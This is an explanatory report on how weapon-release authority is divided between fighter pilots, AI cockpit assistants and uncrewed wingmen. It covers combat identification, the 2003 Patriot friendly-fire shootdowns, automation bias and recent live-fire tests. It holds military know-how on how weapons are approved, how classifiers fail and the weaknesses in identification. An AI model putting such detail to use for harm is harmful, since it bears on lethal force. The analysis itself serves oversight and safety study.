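# Who may release a weapon when fighter pilots command AI assistants and uncrewed wingmen

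## The steps of an air attack and who can perform them

An uncrewed wingman is an armed or sensor-carrying aircraft with nobody on board that flies missions with a crewed fighter. The US Air Force calls it a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). Airbus, which is preparing two types for the German Air Force, calls it an uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft (UCCA). A wingman receives a task, whereas many other drones need an operator to manage every manoeuvre. When a Eurofighter pilot orders it to scan a sector, it computes its own route, runs its sensors and sends the results to the cockpit.

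Fighter cockpits are gaining AI assistants, software that advises the pilot, for instance by ranking threats or recommending a shot. *Unlocking Sixth-Gen Air Power*, a spring 2024 paper by Trevor Taylor and Isabella Antinozzi for the London defence think tank RUSI, gives one reason for automating the cockpit: a pilot may receive so much information that a machine has to take over most of the physical flying.

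Fighter pilots have never done all the work of an attack themselves. RUSI notes that in the Battle of Britain the Royal Air Force relied on ground radars, analysts and a ground-based command system as well as its fighters. Software can now perform stages that used to need a person's judgement about what to attack. We need to know what the stages are before we can ask who may release a weapon.

### From detection to assessment

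Armed forces call the sequence of an attack the kill chain. US doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Arguments about human control mostly concern what happens inside "target" and "engage", so a finer division is more useful here: detect, track, identify, decide, approve, release, guide and assess. The order is not rigid, because tracking continues throughout and an identification can change after someone has approved the attack.

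Detection means that a sensor registers something, such as a radar echo, heat or a radio signal. Sensors usually detect a target before the pilot sees it. A wingman can fly ahead with its radar on while the fighter keeps its own radar off to stay harder to find. In *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, Anderson (2025), a US Air Force colonel at NATO's air power centre in Germany, proposes sending uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft into defended airspace to find moving targets and notify a fighter pilot. Missiles can also detect targets, some while still on the wing and others only once the seeker, the sensor in the nose, switches on in flight.

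Tracking joins successive detections into a path with a speed and a heading. Computers have done this for decades. More of the data will come through a combat cloud, the network and software that share sensor data, targets and tasks among crewed and uncrewed platforms. The track on a pilot's display may therefore come from an aircraft many kilometres away. Errors at this stage are easy to overlook. If the software merges two nearby aircraft into one track, whatever the pilot learns about one will be applied to both.

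Identification determines what the object is and whose it is. The evidence may be a coded reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder, the kind of radar the object carries, the place it came from or a camera picture. A pilot can weigh this evidence against what else is happening that day. An AI assistant can combine the same evidence into a proposed label, and an uncrewed wingman's software can do so from closer to the target. Some missiles compare what the seeker receives with stored signatures. Every later step depends on the label, but the person who approves the attack may never have seen the evidence for it.

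The next step is to decide whether to attack, with which weapon, from which aircraft and when. This is planning, which is different from giving permission. A pilot can do it alone. An AI assistant can compare the options faster and recommend one, which helps a busy pilot but also steers the pilot's attention towards the option the software ranks first. A wingman's software could also make these decisions if its task is broad enough to allow it.

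Engagement approval is a human decision that a particular target, or a defined set of targets, may be attacked. Software can request, transmit and record this approval, and check whether its conditions still hold, but it cannot grant it. A wingman that fires at something no person has approved, either individually or as part of a set, has fired without approval, however good its sensors are. Approval can be per-target, where a human approves each target before a weapon is released at it, or pre-delegated, where a human approves in advance any target that meets set conditions of type, place and time.

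Weapons release is the act that makes the weapon leave the aircraft, and it may come seconds or hours after the approval. The two could be separated long before AI, and for decades fighter pilots have been able to hold down a button while a computer calculates when to drop the bomb. Uncrewed wingmen have already fired live missiles in trials. Because nobody is on board a wingman, the last command always comes from software. Depending on the design, the software gives that command as soon as a pilot acts or waits until it finds that certain conditions are met. A longer wait leaves more time for the scene to change after the approval.

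Guidance takes the weapon to the target. A laser-guided bomb follows a spot of light that a person or an aircraft keeps on the target. A long-range air-to-air missile typically steers first by position updates from the launching aircraft or another one, then by its own radar. With some weapons, a person can still change the aim point or call off the attack during flight. Once the missile relies on its seeker alone, its software guides it the rest of the way, and some missiles can select among several objects in view.

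Assessment means determining whether the weapon hit and whether another should follow. The pilot may be too far away to see. An uncrewed wingman can stay near the target and send pictures, an AI assistant can compare them with earlier ones, and a few missiles transmit images until impact. Mistaking a hit for a miss can lead directly to the launch of a second missile.

In Airbus's own illustration of the German concept, a single order covers several of these steps. A Eurofighter pilot tasked with destroying an air defence position in a heavily protected zone orders the wingman to do it, and the wingman flies deep into enemy territory and destroys the position with a guided missile. The pilot has plainly decided on the attack and approved it. The illustration does not show whether the pilot looks at the target again when the wingman arrives, or whether the wingman's software confirms the identification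 and releases the missile by itself. Anderson's version adds a reconnaissance aircraft, which reports the target. The pilot then sends a new task to an armed wingman nearby, which attacks or suppresses the air defences. Anderson expects this to shorten the kill chain and keep people out of danger, which is likely. It also means that the pilot approves an attack on a target that one machine has found and another will strike.

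### Where the pilot's authority comes from

A pilot who approves an attack exercises delegated authority. That authority begins with a government, which decides whether to use force and sets the purpose and limits. Rules of engagement turn those limits into orders on when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. In a NATO operation, the member governments agree on the rules together, and each may add a national caveat, which restricts how its own forces may be used.

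Commanders then delegate parts of this authority. The air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs the day's flying, assigns missions and may reserve certain approvals for itself, such as those for targets close to civilians. Controllers on the ground or in a radar aircraft direct the fighters once they are airborne. In air defence, controllers also set how freely crews may fire, so a pilot's authority to shoot at an unidentified aircraft can change within an hour. Under "weapons hold" crews may shoot only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly.

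A pilot cannot give a wingman wider permission than the pilot holds. If the operations centre has reserved approval of a type of target for itself, a pilot's order to the wingman cannot replace that approval, and the software needs some way to represent this limit. Approval can also come from outside the cockpit. Airbus mentions a pilot at a command and control station as an alternative to one in a Eurofighter, so a wingman could receive its task from the ground while a fighter crew flies beside it.

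Anderson argues that NATO's rules of engagement already include measurable limits: geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe-distance charts and estimates of collateral damage. Engineers could write these into a wingman's software and, just as important for Anderson, test whether it obeys them. The argument is convincing for map boundaries, less so for damage estimates, which are only as good as the information about who is in the building, and least so for judging whether an approaching aircraft means to attack. A wingman that respects every measurable limit will not fire outside its permitted area, but it may still choose the wrong target inside it.

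Airbus states that its wingmen will always operate according to the level of autonomy granted to them. This fits well with delegated authority, but Airbus does not specify who grants that level or whether it applies to weapons in the same way as to navigation.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion of such systems mostly uses three labels. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot attack until a person acts. A human is "on the loop" if the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if the system can attack and nobody can intervene.

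Writers do not use the labels consistently. Anderson says that in the usual concept for wingmen, the aircraft makes the non-lethal decisions and a "human on the loop" authorizes any attack. By the definitions above, that person is in the loop, because the attack requires their authorization. Two officers could therefore agree on how a wingman works and still label it differently. Anderson adds that NATO must prepare for warfare with the human out of the loop, but this is an officer's forecast, not alliance policy.

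Even with agreed definitions, labels such as "human in the loop" leave out the most important detail, which is who identifies the target. Suppose a wingman finds a transmitter beside a road and cannot fire until the Eurofighter pilot presses a button. In one design, the wingman sends a camera picture, the pilot recognises a missile battery's radar and presses the button, and the software picks the moment to fire. In another, the software classifies the signal as a missile battery's radar, the cockpit display shows a red symbol with a recommended shot, and the pilot presses the button. Both designs have a human in the loop, but if the transmitter belongs to a civilian airfield, only the pilot with the picture has much chance of noticing.

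If the pilot instead presses the button before take-off, for every radar of that type inside a marked area, the wingman still cannot attack until a person has acted. The label "in the loop" arguably still fits, although the pilot no longer controls how any single target is identified or when any single shot is fired. An observer who looks only at the last minute before a weapon is launched would call the same flight "out of the loop".

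It is more informative to name the step at which a person acts, what that person can see at the time and how late they can still reverse the decision. These details also matter for meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it.

### The programmes

The American CCA programme is the furthest along. The US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics in 2024 to build competing prototypes, and gave both companies production contracts in June 2026. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by the end of July Anduril's first Fury had left the production line in Ohio and General Atomics had begun to build its FQ-42A. Figures for the planned fleet have varied. Anderson gave it as up to 1,000 aircraft. In September, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*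 (Trevithick, 2026) put the plan at no fewer than 500 by 2032, which was more than the service had recently been stating.

The air force selects mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft, and accounts of that competition differ. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counts six companies, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a competition that continues with three other firms. Software will largely determine how the pilot and wingman divide the work, and the service could replace that software while keeping the aircraft.

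France, Germany and Spain had planned their wingmen around a common fighter. It was part of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS, or SCAF in French), which dates from 2017, and was to replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters. On 8 June 2026, AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* quoted a German government official as saying that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had accepted that Dassault and Airbus would not reach an agreement on the fighter. The combat cloud, which the official called the actual core of FCAS and a "nervous system" linking aircraft, drones and other components, was to continue as a European system. At that point this was a declared intention, and the French and German defence ministries had yet to draw up a plan for it. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter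 tech*, noted that the existing FCAS contracts end in 2026.

France and Germany have since pursued the fighter separately. The French budget for 2027 provides €2.74 billion for a phase meant to get a prototype into the air, either nationally or in a new framework, according to Großwald's *France Moves the SCAF Fighter to a New Format* (2026), from a European defence news service. In Germany, Airbus, the missile maker MBDA and six German companies formed an alliance called "Team Gen 6", according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*, published two days after the break. Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026), published in October, says a paper from the German defence ministry reportedly recommends Sweden and Spain, not Britain, as partners for the Eurofighter's successor. FCAS now refers to a network that may have to connect different fighters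 from different countries.

Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 to build a crewed fighter, which the British call Tempest, with a target date of 2035. Britain also has a national programme called FCAS, which is unrelated to the continental programme of the same name. According to RUSI, the British FCAS covers the whole system, including uncrewed aircraft and weapons, while GCAP supplies only the crewed aircraft at its centre. Sharing a fighter therefore does not by itself give the three countries shared wingmen. In 2024, RUSI wrote that American encouragement might draw Japan towards the CCA programme, and that the division of labour between human and machine in the new cockpit was still unclear. At that time, the Royal Air Force envisaged having uncrewed aircraft in service by 2030, before Tempest is ready.

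GCAP has held together so far. According to Großwald's *Britain and Japan Pledge to Accelerate GCAP* (2026), it has a settled lead structure and an agreed division of work, the two issues on which the Franco-German fighter failed. On 21 July 2026 the partners' defence ministers welcomed Canada as an observer (National Defence, *QUADRILATERAL Joint Statement on Canada becoming an Observer to GCAP*, 2026). Observer status gives Canada insight into the programme but no vote, and involves no financial commitment or order, according to Großwald's *Canada Joins GCAP as Its First Observer Nation*.

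Germany may be the next to join GCAP, but its role is uncertain. On 30 November Merz repeated that Germany was interested in taking part, and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, welcomed this. Jiji Press's *Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP* (2026) also reports that Italy's defence minister had reportedly proposed limiting Germany to observer status, and that Berlin is also exploring a fighter with Sweden. Two weeks earlier, Italy had denied opposing German partnership, according to Kington's *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program* (2026).

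Germany does not have to wait for that choice, because its wingmen will first fly with the existing Eurofighter. Airbus intends to put the U740 Valkyrie into operation with the German Air Force by 2029. The aircraft combines the XQ-58 airframe from the American company Kratos with Airbus's mission system, MARS, whose software and computers are meant to let it work with a fighter. Jansen (2026), in *Kampdronen Valkyrie testet i europeisk luftrom*, reports that the Valkyrie first flew in Europe on 29 September 2026, reaching Mach 0.8, and puts the estimated price at about €20 million per aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *Airbus and Kratos Fly Valkyrie Drone in Europe for the First Time*, describes the U740 as the combination of airframe and MARS, but Jansen writes that it still lacks its "European brain", presumably the same system. If so, the flight tested the airframe, and the software for sharing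 an attack with a Eurofighter pilot has not yet been proven in flight on this aircraft.

The Valkyrie is to start with attacks on ground targets. Airbus plans to follow it in the early 2030s with the larger U760 Ravenstorm, which is 13 metres long. The Ravenstorm would use the same mission system and also carry medium- and long-range air-to-air missiles. German pilots could therefore command armed wingmen from a Eurofighter years before any successor to it flies, so the German Air Force will have to decide who approves an attack and who releases the weapon for the Eurofighter first.

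## Identifying the target

Armed forces use the term "combat identification" for working out whose aircraft a track represents. No sensor measures hostility directly. A radar measures an aircraft's position and speed, and the strength and shape of its echo. People or software must infer what type of aircraft it is, which side operates it and whether it is taking part in the fighting. Pilots and radar controllers used to make most of these inferences, but software now makes many of them.

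### The evidence

The most direct method is for an interrogator on the ground or in another aircraft to send a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. This system, identification friend or foe (IFF), is a form of cooperative identification because it works only if the other aircraft takes part. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of an inquiry into a friendly-fire loss, describes five modes of IFF. Mode 1 is unencrypted, while Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes a false reply much harder to produce. NATO's airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, now makes the newer Mode 5 the standard for entering a theatre of operations.

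A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Enemy fighters will not reply, but neither will airliners or friendly fighters with broken transponders or the wrong codes. Armed forces have shot down airliners in error. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the weakness, which had also appeared in many training exercises.

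Signatures can help identify an aircraft without its cooperation. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine leave a pattern in the radar echo that differs between engine types, and a radar with fine enough resolution can also measure the aircraft's length. If the aircraft has its own radar switched on, a passive receiver can compare the pulses with a library of known transmitters. These methods indicate the aircraft's type, but the pilot often also needs to know which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, so even a perfect match to that aircraft would not settle the question. Nor can a receiver match a signal that nobody has recorded.

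Visual identification, by eye or by camera, can establish an aircraft's type and markings. The fighter usually has to come close, which gives up the advantage of a long-range missile, and people make mistakes at close range too. In April 1994, two US F-15 pilots flew past two helicopters over northern Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and 26 people died, according to the congressional audit office (GAO 1997).

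The remaining evidence is where an aircraft came from and how it is flying. If radars have tracked it continuously since it left an enemy airfield, that is strong evidence that it is hostile, unless the software has swapped its track with another aircraft's. Controllers also compare each track with the routes, heights and speeds they have set for friendly aircraft. An aircraft off these routes looks suspicious, but it may only be lost, damaged or short of fuel.

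### Who may declare a track hostile

Commanders decide who turns this evidence into a label. NATO displays use a graded set of identities that includes unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. Control centres assign these identities and distribute the result as the recognised air picture, a shared display of everything in the air. The current edition of NATO's airspace doctrine adds the AWACS, a large radar aircraft with controllers on board, to the bodies that may identify aircraft.

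The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) treats identifying a track, committing a fighter or missile battery against it, and engaging it as three separate authorities. A commander can hold all three or delegate some. A fighter pilot may therefore have permission to shoot at hostile aircraft but still have to wait for a controller to declare a particular aircraft hostile.

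The word "hostile" can cause confusion. In the radio code that US and allied pilots use, a "bandit" is an aircraft known to be an enemy, while "hostile" means that the crew may also fire at it under the rules of engagement. A red symbol on a display normally shows only identity. When an uncrewed wingman's software labels a track "hostile", its designers have to make clear whether the label only identifies an enemy or also permits the crew to fire, because a pilot could mistake the first for the second.

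### Why commanders ask for a second source

Rules of engagement often require two independent kinds of evidence before anyone may declare an aircraft hostile beyond visual range, partly because each method fails in different circumstances. A silent transponder and a radar signal that matches an enemy type are much stronger evidence together than either is alone, since a broken transponder does not make a friendly aircraft's radar resemble an enemy's.

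The other reason is that when friendly and civilian aircraft far outnumber hostile ones, even a small error rate among them produces a noticeable share of the "hostile" labels. Suppose that 200 aircraft are in the air and 10 are hostile. A classifier labels 99% of the hostile aircraft correctly and mislabels 1% of the others as hostile. On average, it labels 9.9 of the 10 hostile aircraft and 1.9 of the 190 others as hostile. So 1.9 of its 11.8 "hostile" labels, or roughly one in six, belong to aircraft that nobody should attack, even though the classifier is 99% accurate on both groups.

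If a second check of the same quality must agree with the first, the benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Hostile aircraft labelled hostile | Others labelled hostile | Share of "hostile" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 9.9 | 1.9 | 84% |
| Second check repeats every error | 9.9 | 1.9 | 84% |
| Second check repeats half of the false alarms, otherwise independent | 9.8 | 0.96 | 91% |
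| Second check fully independent | 9.8 | 0.02 | 99.8% |

Two radars of the same model with the same software and signature library belong near the second row, while a radar and a camera are closer to the last. Requiring two independent checks also means that the force misses about one hostile aircraft in 50 instead of one in 100, and loses time waiting for the second answer. Commanders accept these drawbacks more readily in crowded coalition airspace than when missiles are already on their way.

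### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

These safeguards failed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot, a US ground-based system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, was deployed to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like Patriot's own. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

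On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was the second of a pair of aircraft returning to base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, interrogated the track by IFF and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

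The British inquiry found problems with almost every kind of evidence available to the Patriot crew. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, although the known Iraqi threat justified much narrower ones. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the two airmen. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft were using. Part of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The Tornado was following the published height and speed for its return, but the planners had written that procedure without considering the Patriot positions.

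The crew decided to fire, so there was a human in the loop. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British account explains the error more convincingly, because transponders fail, and a system that counts a missing reply towards the case for firing needs some other way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

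The second shootdown came on 2 April near Karbala, as two F/A-18s flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile. The command centre ordered the batteries to fire two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

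Central Command did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet or say how much time there was to decide. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's finding that the centre "had to quickly launch", and adds that soldiers broke the procedures for bringing the battery to launch status. The pilot's father said that his son saw the launches and tried to evade the missiles, but that they hit in under ten seconds.

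This attack nominally had more safeguards than the one on the Tornado, because two batteries and a headquarters all agreed. Their agreement made them more confident but didn't add much evidence, since both batteries used Patriot equipment, presumably with the same classification logic, and each new report reached people who already expected a missile. The two cases also differ on whether networking helps. The Tornado's attackers had too little information from other units, and the British inquiry thought a wider picture would probably have helped them. In the F/A-18 case, the units were connected and a mistake spread between them.

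The Defense Science Board considered both cases against the volume of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If each flight produced one track, only about 2% of the "hostile" labels from the 99% classifier in the example above would have been right. Patriot did far better, shooting down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, but those two were still almost one in five of the eleven targets in these engagements.

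The board blamed a largely automatic way of operating, which was designed for heavy missile attacks and badly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, fixing Mode 4 and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists changes already under way, including satellite radio links to the higher headquarters with authority over identification and engagement, and better software for classifying objects and matching tracks.

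In a third incident that spring, a US F-16 pilot believed that an enemy air defence radar had targeted the aircraft and fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The radar was damaged, but nobody died. The Valkyrie is to start with ground targets, and an uncrewed wingman that classifies radars by their transmissions could make the same mistake.

### When the pilot sees only a symbol

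Airbus wants uncrewed wingmen to take over forward sensing so the fighter pilot can direct the mission from further back. It describes future combat aircraft as nodes that process and share data across a network, while the pilot keeps "strategic and ethical oversight". The evidence for identifying a target would therefore come from aircraft ahead of the pilot.

The wingman's radar or receiver would typically detect an aircraft first, and its software would then compare the signal with a library and assign a probable identity. The wingman transmits the position, the label and perhaps a confidence value, because these use far less of a data link's capacity than the raw signal or a picture. Fusion software in the fighter or the combat cloud decides which reports from different aircraft refer to the same object, merges them into one track and combines their labels. The pilot sees a single red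 symbol. Unless the designers have provided a way to tell the difference, it looks the same whether it is based on a camera image, an encrypted exchange and ten minutes of unbroken tracking, or on one weak match to a radar library.

Fusion can also count the same evidence twice. In the example of 200 tracks, the odds that a given track is hostile are 10 to 190 before any check. A "hostile" label is 99 times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for any other, so it multiplies the odds by 99 and brings them to about 5 to 1, or 84%. A second independent label multiplies them by 99 again, to about 516 to 1, or 99.8%. Suppose wingman A sends its label to wingman B, which has no useful view of the target but passes the label on as its own. Software that treats the two labels as independent will show 99.8% for an identification that is right only 84% of the time. Engineers can guard against this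 by recording where each piece of evidence came from, but that record has to stay with the evidence through every transfer in the network.

Errors in shared software are harder to guard against. Four wingmen that view a target from different angles provide some independent evidence, since noise or an obstructed view will not affect all of them equally. But a wrong entry in a common signature library will affect all four, and a pilot who sees them agree could then be in much the same position as the command centre near Karbala.

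In February Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that a machine-learning model on an F-35 had resolved ambiguous transmitters and put its own combat identification on the pilot's display, the first time a tactical AI model had done so in flight. Engineers then taught the model a new class of transmitter within minutes and loaded the update for the next flight. The Jerusalem Post reported that the pilot would still review the result and be responsible for the final decision. The company calls the AI's identification independent because it comes from a separate model, but if that model uses the same receivers as the rest of the aircraft's fusion system, both rely on the same sensor data. Fast retraining is useful against an enemy who changes frequencies, though an error in the new label would reach every aircraft that loads the update.

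Other trials have linked sensors more closely to action. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported in August that AI agents had flown intercepts with the X-62, a US Air Force test jet, using live sensor data. In May 2025 the AI agent Centaur took control of a Gripen E in Sweden and cued its pilot to fire at another Gripen playing the enemy. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists sensor data and rules of engagement among the agent's inputs. Because the organisers had chosen the opponent in advance, the flights tested how the agent fights more than how well it identifies an enemy.

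The obvious safeguard is a pilot who questions the label, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people tend to over-rely on automated systems, even when other information contradicts them. One of the few experiments with future officers, reported by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, is more encouraging. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or an enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

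In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, so the reliability information on a cockpit display is likely to affect what the pilot does. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials suggests that the figure includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

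The cadets saw the aircraft and formed a view before the advice arrived. A fighter pilot may lack that advantage, because a pilot who receives only a fused symbol has no first answer to defend. The experiment also could not measure failures to notice something that the software had missed. Experience may not prevent such failures, since *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones.

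Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must verify the target as far as is feasible. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues that wingmen will raise this standard, because a pilot with better sensors and more time has fewer excuses for a mistake. That holds if the better information reaches the pilot. If the wingman sends only its classification of the target, the pilot has more time but little to examine. Khachatryan also proposes recording which sensor inputs the system relayed to the pilot, and running tests in which it deliberately misclassifies a target to see whether the pilot notices. Pilots could pass such a test reliably only if the cockpit displayed some of the sensor evidence along with the classification.

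## Approving each target from the cockpit

Under per-target approval, a person must approve each target before a wingman may fire on it, even if the target is already labelled "hostile". American planners chose this arrangement early. DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* reported in 2022 that Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel expected a person to consent before a wingman released a weapon, and imagined a pilot going through the possible targets with orders like "live, live, die". Major General Scott Jobe thought the pilot would probably mark the target on a screen or press a button. He added that some electronic attacks might need the same approval because they could go as badly wrong as a missile shot.

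### From proposal to launch

Suppose an F-22 pilot has an uncrewed wingman 40 km ahead, and the wingman's software labels an approaching aircraft hostile. The wingman, or software in the combat cloud, proposes an attack, including which wingman should fire which missile. The proposal appears on the pilot's display, ideally with the evidence behind the label.

The pilot then selects the track, which ties the consent to one object. But the fighter and the wingman each keep their own list of tracks, so if two aircraft fly close together, "track 12" in the cockpit may be a different aircraft from "track 12" on the wingman. A careful design would send the target's position, course and time of observation along with the track number, and the wingman would reject the order if its own track did not match.

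Consent should be a separate action, so that a stray touch on a screen in turbulence cannot launch a missile. The fighter's computer turns the consent into a message that names the target, the weapon, the number of missiles and, preferably, when the permission expires. A datalink carries the message to the wingman, which checks that the sender is entitled to give the order and acknowledges it. Engineers have already flown the basic equipment. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) adds that each aircraft carried a software-defined radio for the link.

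The wingman may still be in the wrong place to shoot when the pilot approves the attack. It may have to turn towards the target, climb to give the missile more range and open its weapons bay. Before releasing the missile, its software keeps checking whether the track is still good and whether a friendly aircraft has moved into the way. If all this takes 30 seconds, a target flying at 300 metres per second will have moved 9 km by launch. The target may also have turned for home or started to answer IFF, so the pilot needs a way to cancel, and the cancellation has to reach the wingman before it releases the missile.

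### Compared with the fighter's own missile

Jobe told reporters to think of a wingman as "an extension of your weapons bay". The comparison is accurate in one respect, because the pilot starts an automatic sequence both when pressing the button to fire the fighter's own missile and when giving a wingman consent to fire. For the fighter's own missile, software already calculates whether the target is in range, loads the target's position into the missile, opens the bay doors and ejects the weapon.

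The main difference between firing from the fighter and firing from a wingman is what happens after the pilot presses the button. A missile in the fighter's own bay normally launches within moments, from an aircraft the pilot has flown into position. The pilot knows what is nearby and can hold fire until the last instant. With a wingman, the pilot has to press the button earlier and then rely on software to judge whether the situation is still the one the pilot approved.

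Wingmen can also reduce the danger to the pilot. A fighter pilot who has to come within range of an enemy has a strong reason to shoot early. If a wingman takes that risk instead, the pilot can wait for a better identification, even if the uncrewed aircraft may be lost. This advantage depends on commanders being willing to lose wingmen, and the American ones, at about a third of the price of an F-35A, are still too expensive to treat as disposable.

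### The live firings

Armed drones have fired at aircraft before. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* reports that a US Predator fired a short-range Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25, which then shot the Predator down, and that a Reaper destroyed a target drone in a 2017 test. Crews on the ground flew those drones remotely, whereas the newer aircraft fly themselves and carry radar-guided missiles that reach well beyond visual range.

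Accounts of four such firings appear in Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025), Boeing (2025), Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), and D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026).

| Aircraft | Date | Who or what found the target | Who approved the shot | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
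| Kizilelma (Turkey) | 29 November 2025 | The drone's own radar | Baykar does not say | Jet-powered drone, hit |
| MQ-28 (Australia) | 8 December 2025 | The crew of an F/A-18F fighter | An operator in an E-7A radar aircraft | Jet-powered drone, destroyed |
| YFQ-44A (US) | July 2026 | Software received a track from elsewhere | An operator, location not given | Digital |
| YFQ-42A (US) | November 2026 | No real aircraft to find | A human operator, under US Air Force policy | Digital |

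The Turkish test is the hardest to interpret. Five F-16s flew with the Kizilelma, some carrying senior officers as observers. TWZ asked whether the F-16s, a ground station or both controlled the drone, and whether an F-16 might have supplied the target's position. Baykar says the Kizilelma detected and tracked the target with its own radar, which answers the question about the target's position but not who controlled the drone. Yaylali reports in *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* that the drone's IFF system and datalink were also working during the engagement. Neither account explains whether the IFF result influenced the decision to fire.

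Australia has described the division of work in much more detail. The MQ-28, the F/A-18F and the E-7A took off from separate places, and once they were airborne an operator in the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28. The fighter crew identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorization from the E-7A and fired. People identified the target and approved the attack, so although Boeing calls the engagement autonomous, the autonomy was mostly in the flying and firing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* notes that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could have identified the target by itself.

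The approval in that test came from an operator aboard an E-7A, a converted airliner full of controllers, rather than from a fighter cockpit. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the MQ-28 as a loyal wingman to the E-7A. The E-7A may be a better place to approve an attack, since an operator at a console does not have to fly a fighter at the same time and can see more of the sky. But the operator approved a target that a different crew had identified, and in a real battle would have had to trust that identification or find some way to check it.

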